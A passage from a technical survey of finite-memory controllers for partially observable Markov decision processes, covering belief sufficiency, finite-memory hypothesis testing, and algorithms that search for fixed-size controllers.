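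All three kinds of rule fail with probability 1. An agent that always plays a returns to Y or Y′ after two or three steps, each equally likely, so it spends two fifths of its time there. Always playing b gives the same result by symmetry. Under fixed odds, every step from one of the other four states has a fixed chance of entering Y or Y′, so the visits never stop. A fair coin is the best of these rules, but an agent using it still spends a third of its time in Y or Y′.

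The successful controller has two memory states, which we can also call a and b. In each it plays the action of that name and then switches to the other. If the hidden state is X when the controller is about to play a, the next state is X′, and playing b leads back to X. Z′ and Z form a similar loop. Pairs of a hidden state and a memory state therefore contain two recurrent classes, meaning groups that a run never leaves and whose members it visits infinitely often:

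$$\{(X,a),\,(X',b)\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{(Z',a),\,(Z,b)\}.$$

Neither loop contains Y or Y′. A run that starts outside these loops soon enters one. From Y the hidden state moves to X or Z. One of these is the right state for the next action, and the other leads straight back to Y. The same is true of Y′ with X′ and Z′. So each visit to Y or Y′ has probability 1/2 of being the last, and the average number of visits per run is 4/3.

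### The exact belief under alternation

The set of possible states stays the same throughout, but the probabilities inside it do not. Suppose the first move has left the six states equally likely and the controller plays a next. Applying the transitions to the exact belief gives:

| Last action | X and Z′ together | X′ and Z together | Y and Y′ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
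| a | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| b | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| a | 1/12 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| b | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The combined probability of Y and Y′ halves every two steps but never reaches zero, so they always remain in the set of possible states. After each a, most of the remaining probability is on X′ and Z, for which b is the safe action. After each b, most of it is on X and Z′, for which a is safe.

An agent that tracked the exact belief could play a whenever X and Z′ together are at least as likely as X′ and Z, and b otherwise. From the even start, this rule produces exactly the alternating sequence. The example therefore proves that tracking the set of possible states is not enough, but it is not evidence against tracking probabilities. Readers who take "belief" in these papers to mean a probability distribution will think the result is much stronger than it is.

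The two memory states even pass the rounding test. Memory state a stands for an even split between X and Z′, and memory state b for an even split between X′ and Z. Playing a turns the first split exactly into the second, and playing b turns the second back into the first. The line where the two pairs are equally likely divides the space of beliefs into the two regions, so both are convex.

The agent observes nothing, so the second memory state serves only as a clock. Since the sequence of actions is also fixed, the exact belief depends only on the step number. A two-phase clock can therefore follow the belief as it swings back and forth, without storing any probabilities.

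### Visible failures and long-run rewards

In the first version the agent never finds out whether it is failing. Chatterjee and colleagues changed this by adding a seventh state, B, with its own observation. Y and Y′ now lead to B and to each of their two old successors with probability 1/3 each. From B the agent returns to one of the original six states at random, and the aim is to visit B only finitely often. Rules based on the set of possible states fail again, but under alternation the expected number of visits to B after the first move is only 1/2.

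In this version, the agent is certain of the hidden state whenever it sees B, but its memory may be in either phase because B can occur at both odd and even steps. The same exact belief therefore goes with two memory states, so the controller fails the function test. The difference between the two memory states isn't useful, because the problem is symmetric between the two actions and a controller that restarted its clock at every visit to B would do just as well.

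Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, assign rewards to the same six states, with 1 in X, X′, Z and Z′ and 0 in Y and Y′, and require a long-run average of exactly 1 with probability 1. Only the alternating controller achieves this. The long-run average is 3/5 if the controller always plays the same action, whichever it is, and 2/3 if it chooses by flipping a fair coin.

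### What has to be remembered besides the set

If the set of possible states is not enough, it is natural to ask what would be. Chatterjee and Chmelík answer this for the long-run average by starting from any successful finite-state controller, however large, and merging its memory states. They merge two memory states if these agree on four things:

- the set of possible states;
- the hidden states from which the controller, continuing from this memory state, would succeed with probability 1;
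- the hidden states that belong to a recurrent class when paired with this memory state;
- the actions the controller might take.

The merged controller chooses at random among the actions in the fourth item, and Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that it still succeeds. Each of the first three items is a subset of the hidden states $S$ and the fourth is a subset of the actions $A$, so a controller needs at most $2^{3|S|+|A|}$ memory states.

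In the six-state example, the two memory states agree on the first two items and differ on the third. Memory state a corresponds to X and Z′, and memory state b to X′ and Z. This extra information identifies the hidden states from which the controller's plan, if continued, would avoid bad outcomes. It includes no estimate of how likely those states are.

For coBüchi objectives, Chatterjee and colleagues obtain a similar bound of $2^{6|S|}$ by a related construction. They extend it to parity objectives, where each hidden state has a whole number called its priority, and whether a run succeeds depends on which priorities occur infinitely often. With $d$ priorities, the bound is $2^{3d|S|}$.

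Two memory states are enough for the example, which has seven hidden states, counting the starting state. For a problem of that size, the coBüchi bound is about 4.4 trillion memory states and the long-run-average bound is about 8.4 million. No general bound can be much better, because some problems require a number of memory states that grows exponentially with the number of hidden states, even when the agent only has to reach a target once.

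Because the bounds limit the search, an algorithm can decide whether any finite-state controller succeeds with probability 1, although it takes exponential time in the worst case. If the agent may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide the question for every coBüchi objective.

The set of possible states is enough if the aim is instead to visit a target infinitely often with probability 1. The agent can choose at random among the actions that keep success possible. From every hidden state in the set, it then has some fixed chance of reaching the target within a limited number of steps, and it can keep trying. This works because the agent needs only one lucky sequence of actions to reach the target. Random choice fails when the agent must stay out of Y and Y′ for ever, because every action must then be right and it will eventually pick a wrong one.

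### A blind player against an opponent

A deterministic rule based on the set of possible states can fail against an opponent, even when the agent only has to reach a target once. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, describe a game in which the opponent secretly chooses one of two starting states and the player has two actions. The player sees nothing until the target is reached, so until then the set of possible states contains both starting states. A deterministic rule based on this set must always choose the same action, and the opponent can choose the starting state from which that action never leads to the target. A player who alternates between the two actions reaches the target with probability 1.

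Choosing actions at random helps here, unlike in the six-state example. In these games, if any strategy reaches the target with positive probability, so does choosing uniformly among all actions at every step. If the opponent sees everything and the player can see which action was randomly selected, random rules based on the set of possible states can reach the target with probability 1 whenever any strategy can. They are not always enough if the player cannot see the selected action. Chatterjee and Doyen point out that earlier work overlooked this difference and therefore claimed too small a memory bound.

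With deterministic strategies, a better-informed player can win from more positions but may need far more memory to do so. An exponential number of memory states is enough for a poorly informed player against an opponent who sees everything. When the player sees everything and the opponent does not, the number needed can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials.

### When occasional certainty makes the set sufficient

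Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, looked for POMDPs in which a rule based on the set of possible states is enough. They call a POMDP weakly revealing if, whatever the agent does, its observations reveal the exact hidden state infinitely often with probability 1. One example is a system that resets from time to time and lets the agent observe each reset.

When the hidden state is revealed, the set of possible states has one member, so it contains as much information as the exact belief. If the controller acts only on the set, the possible continuations have the same probabilities each time the same hidden state is revealed. So if the run keeps returning to some set, every hidden state in that set has a fixed chance of occurring after each revelation, and the run visits it infinitely often. The six-state example lacks this property. Under alternation, Y and Y′ remain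 possible forever, but their probability shrinks towards zero, and the set does not reflect this.

If every move has a one-in-a-hundred chance of revealing the new hidden state, a rule based on the set of possible states can succeed with probability 1. The agent plays a until it learns that it is in X, X′, Z or Z′, then plays a in X and Z′ and b in X′ and Z. These moves have certain outcomes, so the set of possible states has one member from then on and alternates between, say, X and X′. The agent can therefore use the set in place of a clock. But success with probability 1 can still involve a long delay. This agent enters Y or Y′ about 67 times on average before it learns that it is in one of the other four states, compared with 4/3 times for the controller with a clock.

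Belly and colleagues count a run as successful if the highest priority that recurs forever is even. They prove that, under weak revelation, the set of possible states suffices when the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, which covers objectives that require either visiting a target infinitely often or avoiding one from some point on. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, the agent may have to do both at once, and the result no longer holds.

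Their counterexample can be described as a waiting game. Each round begins in a known state, then moves to one of two hidden states, "unready" or "ready", which the agent cannot tell apart. While the agent waits, the game may visibly return to the start. If it has not done so after $n$ steps, the hidden state is still unready with probability $1/2^n$. The agent can commit at any time. Committing leads to a good state if the hidden state is ready and a bad state if it is unready, and the game then returns to the start. The agent must visit the good state infinitely often and the bad state only finitely often.

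It can succeed by committing in round $n$ only after $n$ uninterrupted steps. The expected number of visits to the bad state is then $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$, so the number is finite with probability 1. No finite-state controller can do this, because its waits have bounded length and each commitment carries at least some fixed risk.

A rule based only on the exact belief also fails here. The agent is certain of the hidden state at the start of every round, so such a rule must treat all rounds alike. Either it never commits, or it runs the same risk in every round and visits the bad state infinitely often. The successful strategy needs the round number, which the exact belief does not contain. This does not contradict the theorem that the exact belief is sufficient for maximising a discounted sum of rewards, since the aim here is a condition on the whole infinite run.

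A stricter property removes the restriction on priorities. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new hidden state. Belly and colleagues prove that the set of possible states is then enough for success with probability 1 under every parity objective. They illustrate this with a tiger problem in which the tiger is deadly. Listening gives a growl from the correct side with probability 0.80, a growl from the wrong side with probability 0.15, and an unmistakable sign of the tiger's position with probability 0.05. An agent that must survive with probability 1 should ignore the growls and wait for the sign, which takes twenty listens on average. Even a lead of four growls would make it only 99.9 per cent sure of the tiger's position.

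The probabilities matter again when certain success is impossible. If the agent may listen only once before opening a door, and trusts the growl when no sign comes, it survives with probability 0.85. An agent following a rule based on the set of possible states cannot tell one growl from the other, so it survives with probability 0.525. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses exact beliefs to approximate the best probability of success in strongly revealing problems. Its algorithm lays a fine grid over the space of beliefs, applies Bayes' rule at each grid point and rounds the result to a nearby grid point.

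When the aim is a high long-run average reward, sets of possible states are also enough for part of the problem, but the rest requires probabilities. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, use these sets to find regions in which the agent can remain forever and move from any set to any other. Within the largest such regions, the best long-run average does not depend on the exact starting belief, because the agent can wait until a signal reveals the hidden state and then steer to whichever revealed state it prefers. The delay does not affect an average over an infinite run. The exact belief does matter before the agent settles in a region, because it affects the chance of reaching a good one.

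## Telling two hypotheses apart with a few memory states

Limited memory can hurt an agent even when the hidden state never changes. Suppose an agent receives an endless run of independent signals from one of two known sources and guesses after each signal which source it is. The guesses affect neither the source nor the signals. An agent that counts the signals becomes more certain over time, and its error rate falls to zero. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the lowest long-run error rate for an agent with $m$ memory states, which is always above zero.

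Their controllers must use the same rule for changing memory states at every step, though the rule may be random. With a clock that doesn't count toward their memory, three memory states would be enough to make the error as small as one likes, according to the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023).

### The lowest possible error

Let $P_0(x)$ and $P_1(x)$ be the probabilities of signal $x$ under the two sources. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of source 1 by the likelihood ratio $P_1(x)/P_0(x)$. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest likelihood ratio of any signal divided by the smallest. (Hellman and Cover write $\gamma$, which already stands for the discount factor.) If the two sources are equally likely at the start, the long-run error of a controller with $m$ memory states cannot be less than

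$$\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(m-1)/2}+1},$$

and some controllers come as close to this bound as one likes.

The proof limits how much more one memory state can favour a source than the next. Let $\mu_0(i)$ and $\mu_1(i)$ be the fractions of time the controller spends in memory state $i$ under each source, and number the memory states in order of the ratio $r_i=\mu_1(i)/\mu_0(i)$. Now draw a line between memory states $i$ and $i+1$. Under either source, the controller must cross this line upwards as often as downwards in the long run. Upward crossings start from memory states with ratios of at most $r_i$, so they are at most $r_i L_{\max}$ times as frequent under source 1 as under source 0, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest likelihood ratio. Downward crossings are at least $r_{i+1}L_{\min}$ times as frequent, where $L_{\min}$ is the smallest. Since the two frequencies are equal under each source,

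$$r_{i+1}L_{\min}\le r_i L_{\max}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{r_{i+1}}{r_i}\le\Lambda.$$

There are $m-1$ such lines, so $r_m/r_1$ is at most $\Lambda^{m-1}$. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate under source 0 and $\beta$ the error rate under source 1. The controller guesses source 1 a fraction $1-\beta$ of the time when that is right and $\alpha$ of the time when it is wrong, and the ratio of these cannot exceed $r_m$. In the same way, $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ cannot be less than $r_1$. Together these give

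$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{\alpha\beta}\le\Lambda^{m-1}.$$

The average of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is lowest when they are equal, and solving for their common value gives the bound. This argument assumes the controller can get from any memory state to any other, but the theorem also covers controllers that can get trapped.

### Two counters for two coins

Suppose the sources are two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 for heads and 2/3 for tails, so $\Lambda=2.25$. With two memory states the bound is 0.4, and a controller achieves it by remembering the last toss. With three states the bound is $1/3.25$, or about 0.308.

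The obvious controller with three memory states is a counter that moves up one step after heads and down one step after tails, and stays put when it cannot go further. It guesses the 0.6 coin at the top and the 0.4 coin at the bottom, and either guess will do in the middle. If the coin is in fact the 0.6 coin, upward and downward crossings balance when

$$0.6\,\mu(1)=0.4\,\mu(2), \qquad 0.6\,\mu(2)=0.4\,\mu(3).$$

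The controller therefore spends its time in the bottom, middle and top states in the proportions 4 : 6 : 9. It is wrong whenever it is in the bottom state and, averaged over the two coins, half the time it is in the middle state, so its error is $(4+3)/19$, or 0.368.

This counter wastes almost a third of its time in the middle, where its guess is no better than chance. Hellman and Cover's remedy is to make the end states sticky. When a toss would take the counter out of an end state, it moves only with a small probability $\delta$ and otherwise ignores the toss. The balance equations become

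$$0.6\,\delta\,\mu(1)=0.4\,\mu(2), \qquad 0.6\,\mu(2)=0.4\,\delta\,\mu(3),$$

with solutions in the proportions $4 : 6\delta : 9$. The error is $(4+3\delta)/(13+6\delta)$, which approaches 4/13, or 0.308, as $\delta$ shrinks.

| Probability $\delta$ of leaving an end state | Time in the middle | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain counter) | 31.6% | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 0.316 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.309 |
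| 0 | none after the first toss | 0.400 |

The last row shows why no controller attains the bound. Reducing $\delta$ always helps until it reaches zero, when the counter stays permanently at the end where the first toss sent it and does no better than a controller with two memory states. The proof leads to the same conclusion, because a controller with three memory states could meet the bound only if it spent no time in the middle state and yet kept passing through it, which is impossible.

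A small $\delta$ also makes the counter slow. With $\delta=0.01$ and the 0.6 coin, the counter takes 167 tosses on average to leave the bottom state after an unlucky start. The delay doesn't affect the long-run error, but it would matter in a short run.

If the sources are not mirror images, the two end states need different exit probabilities. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) restate the construction with exit probabilities $\delta$ and $\kappa\delta$, and choose $\kappa$ to make the two kinds of error equally likely.

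With so little memory, evidence may hardly be worth collecting when one source is much likelier at the start. For starting probabilities $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, Hellman and Cover's general formula is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\Lambda^{m-1}}-1}{\Lambda^{m-1}-1}.$$

If the 0.6 coin has a starting probability of 0.8, an agent that ignores every toss and always guesses this coin has an error of 0.2. An agent with three memory states can reduce this only to 0.197. Once the starting probability exceeds 0.835, it cannot do better than always guessing the 0.6 coin.

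### Evidence that the best controllers ignore

The best small controllers respond only to the signals with the largest and smallest likelihood ratios, whereas Bayes' rule uses every signal whose ratio differs from 1. This also follows from the proof, because two neighbouring memory states can differ by the full factor $\Lambda$ only if the strongest signal for source 1 causes every upward move and the strongest signal for source 0 causes every downward move.

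Suppose the agent sees the coin's tosses in batches of three and learns only the number of heads in each batch. Three heads multiply the odds of the 0.6 coin by 3.375, and two heads multiply them by 1.5. A sticky counter with three memory states that moves up after any majority of heads and down after any majority of tails can reduce its error to 0.228. If it moves only after three heads or three tails, its error can approach 0.081, even though it ignores 72 per cent of the batches. Waiting for strong evidence does not increase the error when the run is endless, but using one of the counter's few steps on weak evidence does.

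### Without random moves

For the two coins and three memory states, the plain counter is the best deterministic controller. None of the 729 possible deterministic update rules has an error below 0.368. Forbidding random moves therefore raises the error by about a fifth. The difference grows with the memory budget, as these results for eight memory states show:

| Controller with eight memory states | Error |
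|---|---|
| Stores the last three tosses and guesses by majority | 0.352 |
| Plain counter | 0.165 |
| Sticky counter, as $\delta$ approaches zero | 0.055 |

Storing tosses in order is especially wasteful, because the order is irrelevant to which coin it is.

For these coins, one extra bit of memory always more than makes up for the lack of random moves. The extra bit doubles the number of memory states from $k$ to $2k$, and a plain counter with $2k$ states has an error of $1/(1.5^k+1)$, which is the bound for $k+1$ states with random moves. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that some fixed number of extra bits is enough in every problem of this kind, whatever the memory size.

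That fixed number can be very large, however. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, showed that for any memory budget there are problems in which every deterministic controller within that budget is barely better than chance, while a random one with two memory states is almost always right. Suppose a controller must tell apart two coins, one that lands tails once in a hundred tosses and one that does so once in ten thousand. A single tail is strong evidence for the first coin, but equally strong evidence for the second requires hundreds of heads in a row. A deterministic controller with two memory states has an error of at least 0.495. A random controller with two states that switches its guess to the first coin after any tail, and to the second after a head with probability 0.001, has an error of 0.09. The random move replaces a counter that would need about a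 thousand memory states.

A controller that has to extract random bits from its signals must store them, which uses up memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, point out that without outside randomness, a controller cannot make any move less likely than its rarest signal. This limits how much the time it spends in different memory states can vary. For coins that land heads with probabilities 0.9999 and 0.4, their result implies that each extra memory state divides a deterministic controller's error by at most about 2.3, on average over large memory budgets. With random moves, each extra state divides the error by about 122.

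### How the sticky counter compares with the exact belief

The sticky counter's higher memory states still correspond to higher probabilities of the 0.6 coin. For any $\delta$ above zero, the long-run probability of that coin is 4/13 given the bottom state, 1/2 given the middle one and 9/13 given the top one. But the counter fails the function test because histories with the same exact belief can end in different memory states. If it starts in the middle and sees heads then tails, it moves to the top and very probably stays there. If it sees tails then heads, it very probably ends at the bottom. Both histories leave the two coins equally likely. A single history can also lead to different memory states, because the moves out of the end states are random. This randomness affects what the agent remembers, unlike the random choice of actions by a controller with one memory state. The counter's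 guess in each end state is fixed.

After many tosses, the exact belief and the memory state are only weakly related. Suppose $\delta=0.01$ and the agent has tossed the 0.6 coin ten thousand times. The exact belief in this coin is then practically 1, but the counter still spends about 31 per cent of its time at the bottom. The top memory state therefore mixes histories that make the 0.6 coin practically certain with histories that practically rule it out, in a ratio of nine to four. It does not represent exact beliefs near 9/13, which almost never occur so late in the run.

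The rounding test is harder to apply. With the three probabilities above as the representative beliefs, the sticky counter fails it wherever one draws the regions. After heads in the middle memory state, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.6 coin from 0.5 to 0.6. After tails in the top state, it lowers the probability from 9/13 to the same 0.6. A rounding scheme must therefore go to the same memory state in both cases, but the sticky counter always moves to the top in the first and occasionally moves to the middle in the second. If 0.6 belongs to the top region, a rounding scheme can never leave the top, and its error is 0.4. If 0.6 belongs to the middle region, the scheme can never reach the top.

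### Wilson's reasoner with coarse beliefs

A good reply to this comes from *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014), which analyses an agent who makes only one guess, at an unknown time. After each signal, the run ends with fixed probability $\eta$ and the agent must guess. Like Sinha and Mahajan, Wilson treats the agent at different steps as a team of players, each of whom knows only the current memory state and the latest signal. In the best controller, each player acts as if maximising the expected payoff. On this view, the controller does reason from beliefs, but it uses the probabilities given the memory state instead of the exact belief.

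The conditional test becomes meaningful for changes of memory state when the run can end. In Hellman and Cover's endless problem, changing a single move has no effect on the long-run error, so every move passes the test. When the run can end, a wrong move can lead to a wrong final guess. Wilson (2003), the working version of the paper, proves that every optimal controller still passes: given the probabilities attached to its memory state and the latest signal, no other move or guess would do better with the rest of the controller unchanged. The proof depends on a constant chance of ending and on the agent not discounting the final payoff.

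For the two coins, this test distinguishes the three kinds of counter. Suppose $\eta$ is very small, the counter is at the top, and a tail comes up. The reasoner must decide whether to stay or move to the middle.

- With the plain counter, the probability of the 0.6 coin is 0.6 after the tail, and staying is better whenever it exceeds 0.533. The reasoner would ignore the tail, but the counter moves.
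- If the counter never leaves an end state, the top means only that the first toss was heads. The probability is 0.5 after the tail, and staying is better only above 0.6. The reasoner would move, but the counter stays.
- A sticky counter with the right $\delta$ makes the two choices equally good, so the reasoner has no objection to a random choice between them.

The best deterministic controller therefore fails the conditional test, and random moves fix this, as the coin flip did with one memory state. If $\eta$ is one in ten thousand and both ends use the same $\delta$, the best $\delta$ is about 0.014 and the error is 0.310. Wilson finds that as $\eta$ tends to zero, the best exit probability also tends to zero, but more slowly. The counter therefore almost always stays put when it gets contrary evidence at either end, but it still has time to switch hypotheses before the run stops.

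Wilson's reasoner also comes close to passing the rounding test. *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers* (Hu, 2022) restates the result in terms of intervals. Each memory state has a belief and an interval of beliefs. After a signal, the controller applies Bayes' rule to the current state's belief and moves to the state whose interval contains the updated belief. It may choose at random only if the updated belief lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals. With $\eta$ at one in ten thousand, a tail in the top state lowers the probability of the 0.6 coin to 0.5986, which is exactly on the boundary. A head in the middle state raises it to 0.6000, just inside the top interval. The two values differ slightly because the finite run makes the top state a little less informative.

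This is rounding with coherent regions, except that the beliefs do not determine how often the controller should move from the boundary. An indifferent reasoner would accept any exit probability $\delta$, but only one value makes the reasoner indifferent, because $\delta$ affects both the attached beliefs and the boundary. The beliefs and the moves therefore have to be found together, rather than by choosing representative beliefs first and deriving the moves from them.

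The same intervals also describe controllers that behave quite differently. In the supplement to the 2014 paper, Wilson gives an example with a lopsided prior and lopsided signals in which the best controller with three memory states never leaves one of its end states, and its middle state is either unused or a duplicate. Hu keeps the chance of ending fixed and lets one signal become almost conclusive. Unless the starting belief is too lopsided, the best controller then responds to this signal by jumping from any memory state to the bottom one, and never leaves it.

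A controller can pass and still have attached beliefs that are far from the exact belief. As $\eta$ tends to zero, the beliefs in Wilson's best controller are those of an agent who remembers exactly $m-1$ signals. With three memory states and the two coins, the top state stands for two heads, the middle state for one head and one tail, and the bottom state for two tails. Moving from the middle to the top replaces a remembered tail with a head, so one toss changes the belief as much as two tosses should. After one head, the exact belief in the 0.6 coin is 0.60 and the attached belief is 0.69. When heads lead by ten, the exact belief is 0.98, but the attached belief still cannot exceed 0.69. Wilson uses this pattern to explain why people are often overconfident after weak evidence and underconfident after strong evidence.

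As in the tiger problem, a useless controller can pass the conditional test. A controller that always guesses the 0.6 coin passes if its moves between memory states don't depend on the tosses, because every memory state then leaves the two coins equally likely and leads to the same guess. Its error is 0.5. Even Wilson's best controller does not satisfy the stricter reasoner, who plans as if memory were unlimited from now on. When a tail comes up in the top state, the sticky counter usually keeps no record of it, whereas that reasoner would record it and every later toss, and would almost certainly identify the coin if the run lasted long enough.

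## Controllers of fixed size computed for benchmark problems

Hellman and Cover could derive a formula for the lowest error at every memory size because their hidden state never changes and the agent's guesses do not affect the signals. Most POMDPs have no such formula, so researchers set a memory limit and have a computer search for the best controller within it. Their test problems are mostly small mazes, corridors and networks. The resulting controllers are useful evidence about beliefs because most of these searches never apply Bayes' rule.

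### The value of a candidate

A search must be able to evaluate any controller it considers. The linear equations for the value of a deterministic controller extend to stochastic ones. If memory state $m$ takes action $a$ with probability $P(a\mid m)$ and moves to $m'$ with probability $P(m'\mid m,a,o)$ after observation $o$, the value $V(m,s)$ of starting in memory state $m$ and hidden state $s$ satisfies

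$$V(m,s)=\sum_a P(a\mid m)\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\sum_{m'}P(m'\mid m,a,o)\,V(m',s')\Bigr].$$

The controller's values $V(m,s)$ satisfy one equation for each pair of a memory state $m$ and a hidden state $s$, and a computer can solve these equations exactly. The equations hold because the current pair determines the probabilities of the next pair, as Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) point out in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*. If the agent starts in memory state $m_0$ with the hidden state distributed according to $b_0$, the controller's value is $\sum_s b_0(s)V(m_0,s)$. The only belief in the calculation is $b_0$, which is never updated.

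In a small example, a combination lock opens when the agent presses red, red and green in that order, and a wrong press has no effect. The agent sees nothing until the lock opens, and its goal is to use as few presses as possible. The hidden state is which of the three presses the lock needs next.

An agent with three memory states opens the lock in three presses. With two memory states, one for each button, it can alternate between the buttons, starting with red. The second press is then wasted and the lock opens on the fourth. Counting presses instead of discounted rewards, the equations give these values:

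| Stage of the lock | Presses left from memory state "red" | Presses left from memory state "green" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

At stage 2, for example, pressing green does nothing and the controller moves to "red", so the entry for "green" is one more than the entry for "red".

### Branch and bound

Trying every controller is rarely possible. With four memory states, four actions and nine observations, there are about $10^{24}$ ways to assign an action to each memory state and a next memory state to each pair of memory state and observation. Meuleau and colleagues use branch and bound, which can discard many candidates at once and is still guaranteed to find the best deterministic controller.

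The algorithm builds a controller one choice at a time, first the actions, then the starting memory state, then the moves between memory states. After each choice, it calculates how well an agent could do if it saw the hidden state whenever it made one of the remaining choices. This value is an upper bound on how well any completion of the partial controller can do. If the bound is no better than the value of a complete controller already found, the algorithm drops all those completions. The actions have to come first because, until some of them are fixed, the agent can act as if the whole problem were visible, and the bound rules nothing out.

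The lock needs only a few such steps. If both memory states press the same button, the lock never opens, so one must press red and the other green. If the controller starts in the red state, the lower bound is three presses, the number needed by an agent that could see the stage. If the red state always leads back to itself, the agent never presses green. If it leads to the green state, the bound rises to four presses, and a controller that then returns to the red state achieves it. Starting in the green state wastes the first press, so even an agent that could see the stage would need four. This is no better than the controller already found, so the search ends.

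The algorithm can also skip controllers that differ only in how the memory states are numbered, which can reduce the work by a factor of up to $n!$ for $n$ memory states. For slippery mazes that require four memory states, Meuleau and colleagues found the best controller in under six hours, even when the maze had almost a thousand hidden states. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden states. It grows much faster with the number of memory states, so the method suits large problems with simple solutions.

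### Why most searches settle for a local optimum

Meuleau and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard. Like Lusena and colleagues, they view the controller as a memoryless rule for pairs of a hidden state and a memory state. Michael Littman had already shown that finding the best memoryless rule is NP-hard.

Random choices make the problem harder still. According to Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, the deterministic problem is NP-complete, while the stochastic one is ETR-complete. ETR-complete problems are at least as hard as any in NP and amount to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) prove in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that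 finding a stochastic controller is equivalent to choosing unknown probabilities in a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one.

Many methods therefore start with some controller and improve it gradually. One of these is bounded policy iteration, which Poupart and Boutilier published in 2003 and which Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2009) describe in *Optimizing fixed-size stochastic controllers for POMDPs and decentralized POMDPs*. It first solves the value equations for the current controller. Then it takes one memory state $m$ at a time and looks for new probabilities that would improve it in every hidden state. Let $x_a$ be the new probability of action $a$, and $x_{m',a,o}$ the probability of taking $a$ and moving to $m'$ if $o$ follows. The method maximises $\varepsilon$ subject to

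$$V(m,s)+\varepsilon\le\sum_a\Bigl[x_aR(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\sum_{m'}x_{m',a,o}V(m',s')\Bigr]\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The probabilities must not be negative, the $x_a$ must add up to 1, and for each action and observation the $x_{m',a,o}$ must add up to $x_a$. The old values $V$ are fixed, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, the method gives the memory state the new probabilities and evaluates the controller again. It stops when it cannot improve any memory state.

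The method can stop at a poor controller because it treats the values as fixed. In Singh and colleagues' problem with hidden states A and B, a controller with one memory state that always takes action 1 is worth −8 from A and −10 from B at a discount factor of 0.9. Taking action 2 once and then returning to action 1 is worth −8.2 from A and −6.2 from B. Any use of action 2 raises the value from B but lowers it from A, so the largest $\varepsilon$ is zero and the method stops. Yet choosing the action by a fair coin at every step is worth 0 from both hidden states. The linear program does not find this improvement because it values each change as if the agent returned to the old rule after one step.

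A variant, biased bounded policy iteration, weights each hidden state by how often it occurs under the controller and permits a small loss in any of them. In the same example, a permitted loss of 0.1 produces exactly the fair coin. With a permitted loss of 0.2, the program switches entirely to action 2, which is worth no more than action 1 when the hidden states are equally likely at the start. Amato and colleagues note that choosing these settings well can require knowledge of the problem or a lot of experimentation.

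Their own method lets the values change together with the probabilities. It uses a variable $z(m,s)$ for the value of each pair and a variable $x(m',a,m,o)$ for the probability of taking $a$ in $m$ and moving to $m'$ if $o$ follows. The aim is to maximise $\sum_s b_0(s)z(m_0,s)$ under three kinds of constraint. The values must satisfy the value equations:

$$z(m,s)=\sum_a\Bigl[\sum_{m'}x(m',a,m,\bar o)\,R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\sum_{m'}x(m',a,m,o)\,z(m',s')\Bigr].$$

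The $x$ variables must be proper probabilities. Finally,

$$\sum_{m'}x(m',a,m,o)=\sum_{m'}x(m',a,m,\bar o)$$

must hold for every observation $o$, where $\bar o$ is any one observation chosen in advance. This stops the action from depending on an observation that has not yet arrived. Amato and colleagues prove that an optimal solution of this program is an optimal stochastic controller of the given size for the given start.

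For Singh and colleagues' problem, the constraints reduce the objective to $-9(1-2p)^2$. This curve has a single peak, so a method that climbs it will find the best rule. Larger problems generally have many peaks. For instance, exchanging the labels of two memory states leaves a controller's value unchanged, but an equal mixture of the two versions is often much worse than either. The products of $x$ and $z$ in the value equations cause this difficulty by making the program nonlinear.

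A standard solver can find a local optimum but cannot determine whether a better solution exists elsewhere. Amato and colleagues started their solver from ten random deterministic controllers for each size and reported the average value. They note that global methods exist in theory but doubt that these could handle even small POMDPs.

Another approach keeps the guarantee by restricting the search to deterministic controllers. Kumar, Mostafa and Zilberstein (2016) use it for teams of agents in *Dual formulations for optimizing Dec-POMDP controllers*. Their variables measure how much discounted time the controllers spend in each combination of memory states, hidden state and actions. For one agent, let $x(m)$ be the total time in $m$, $x(m,a)$ the part of it in which the agent takes $a$, and $\pi(a\mid m)$ a choice that must be 0 or 1. Their program requires

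$$x(m)-x(m,a)\le\frac{1-\pi(a\mid m)}{1-\gamma}.$$

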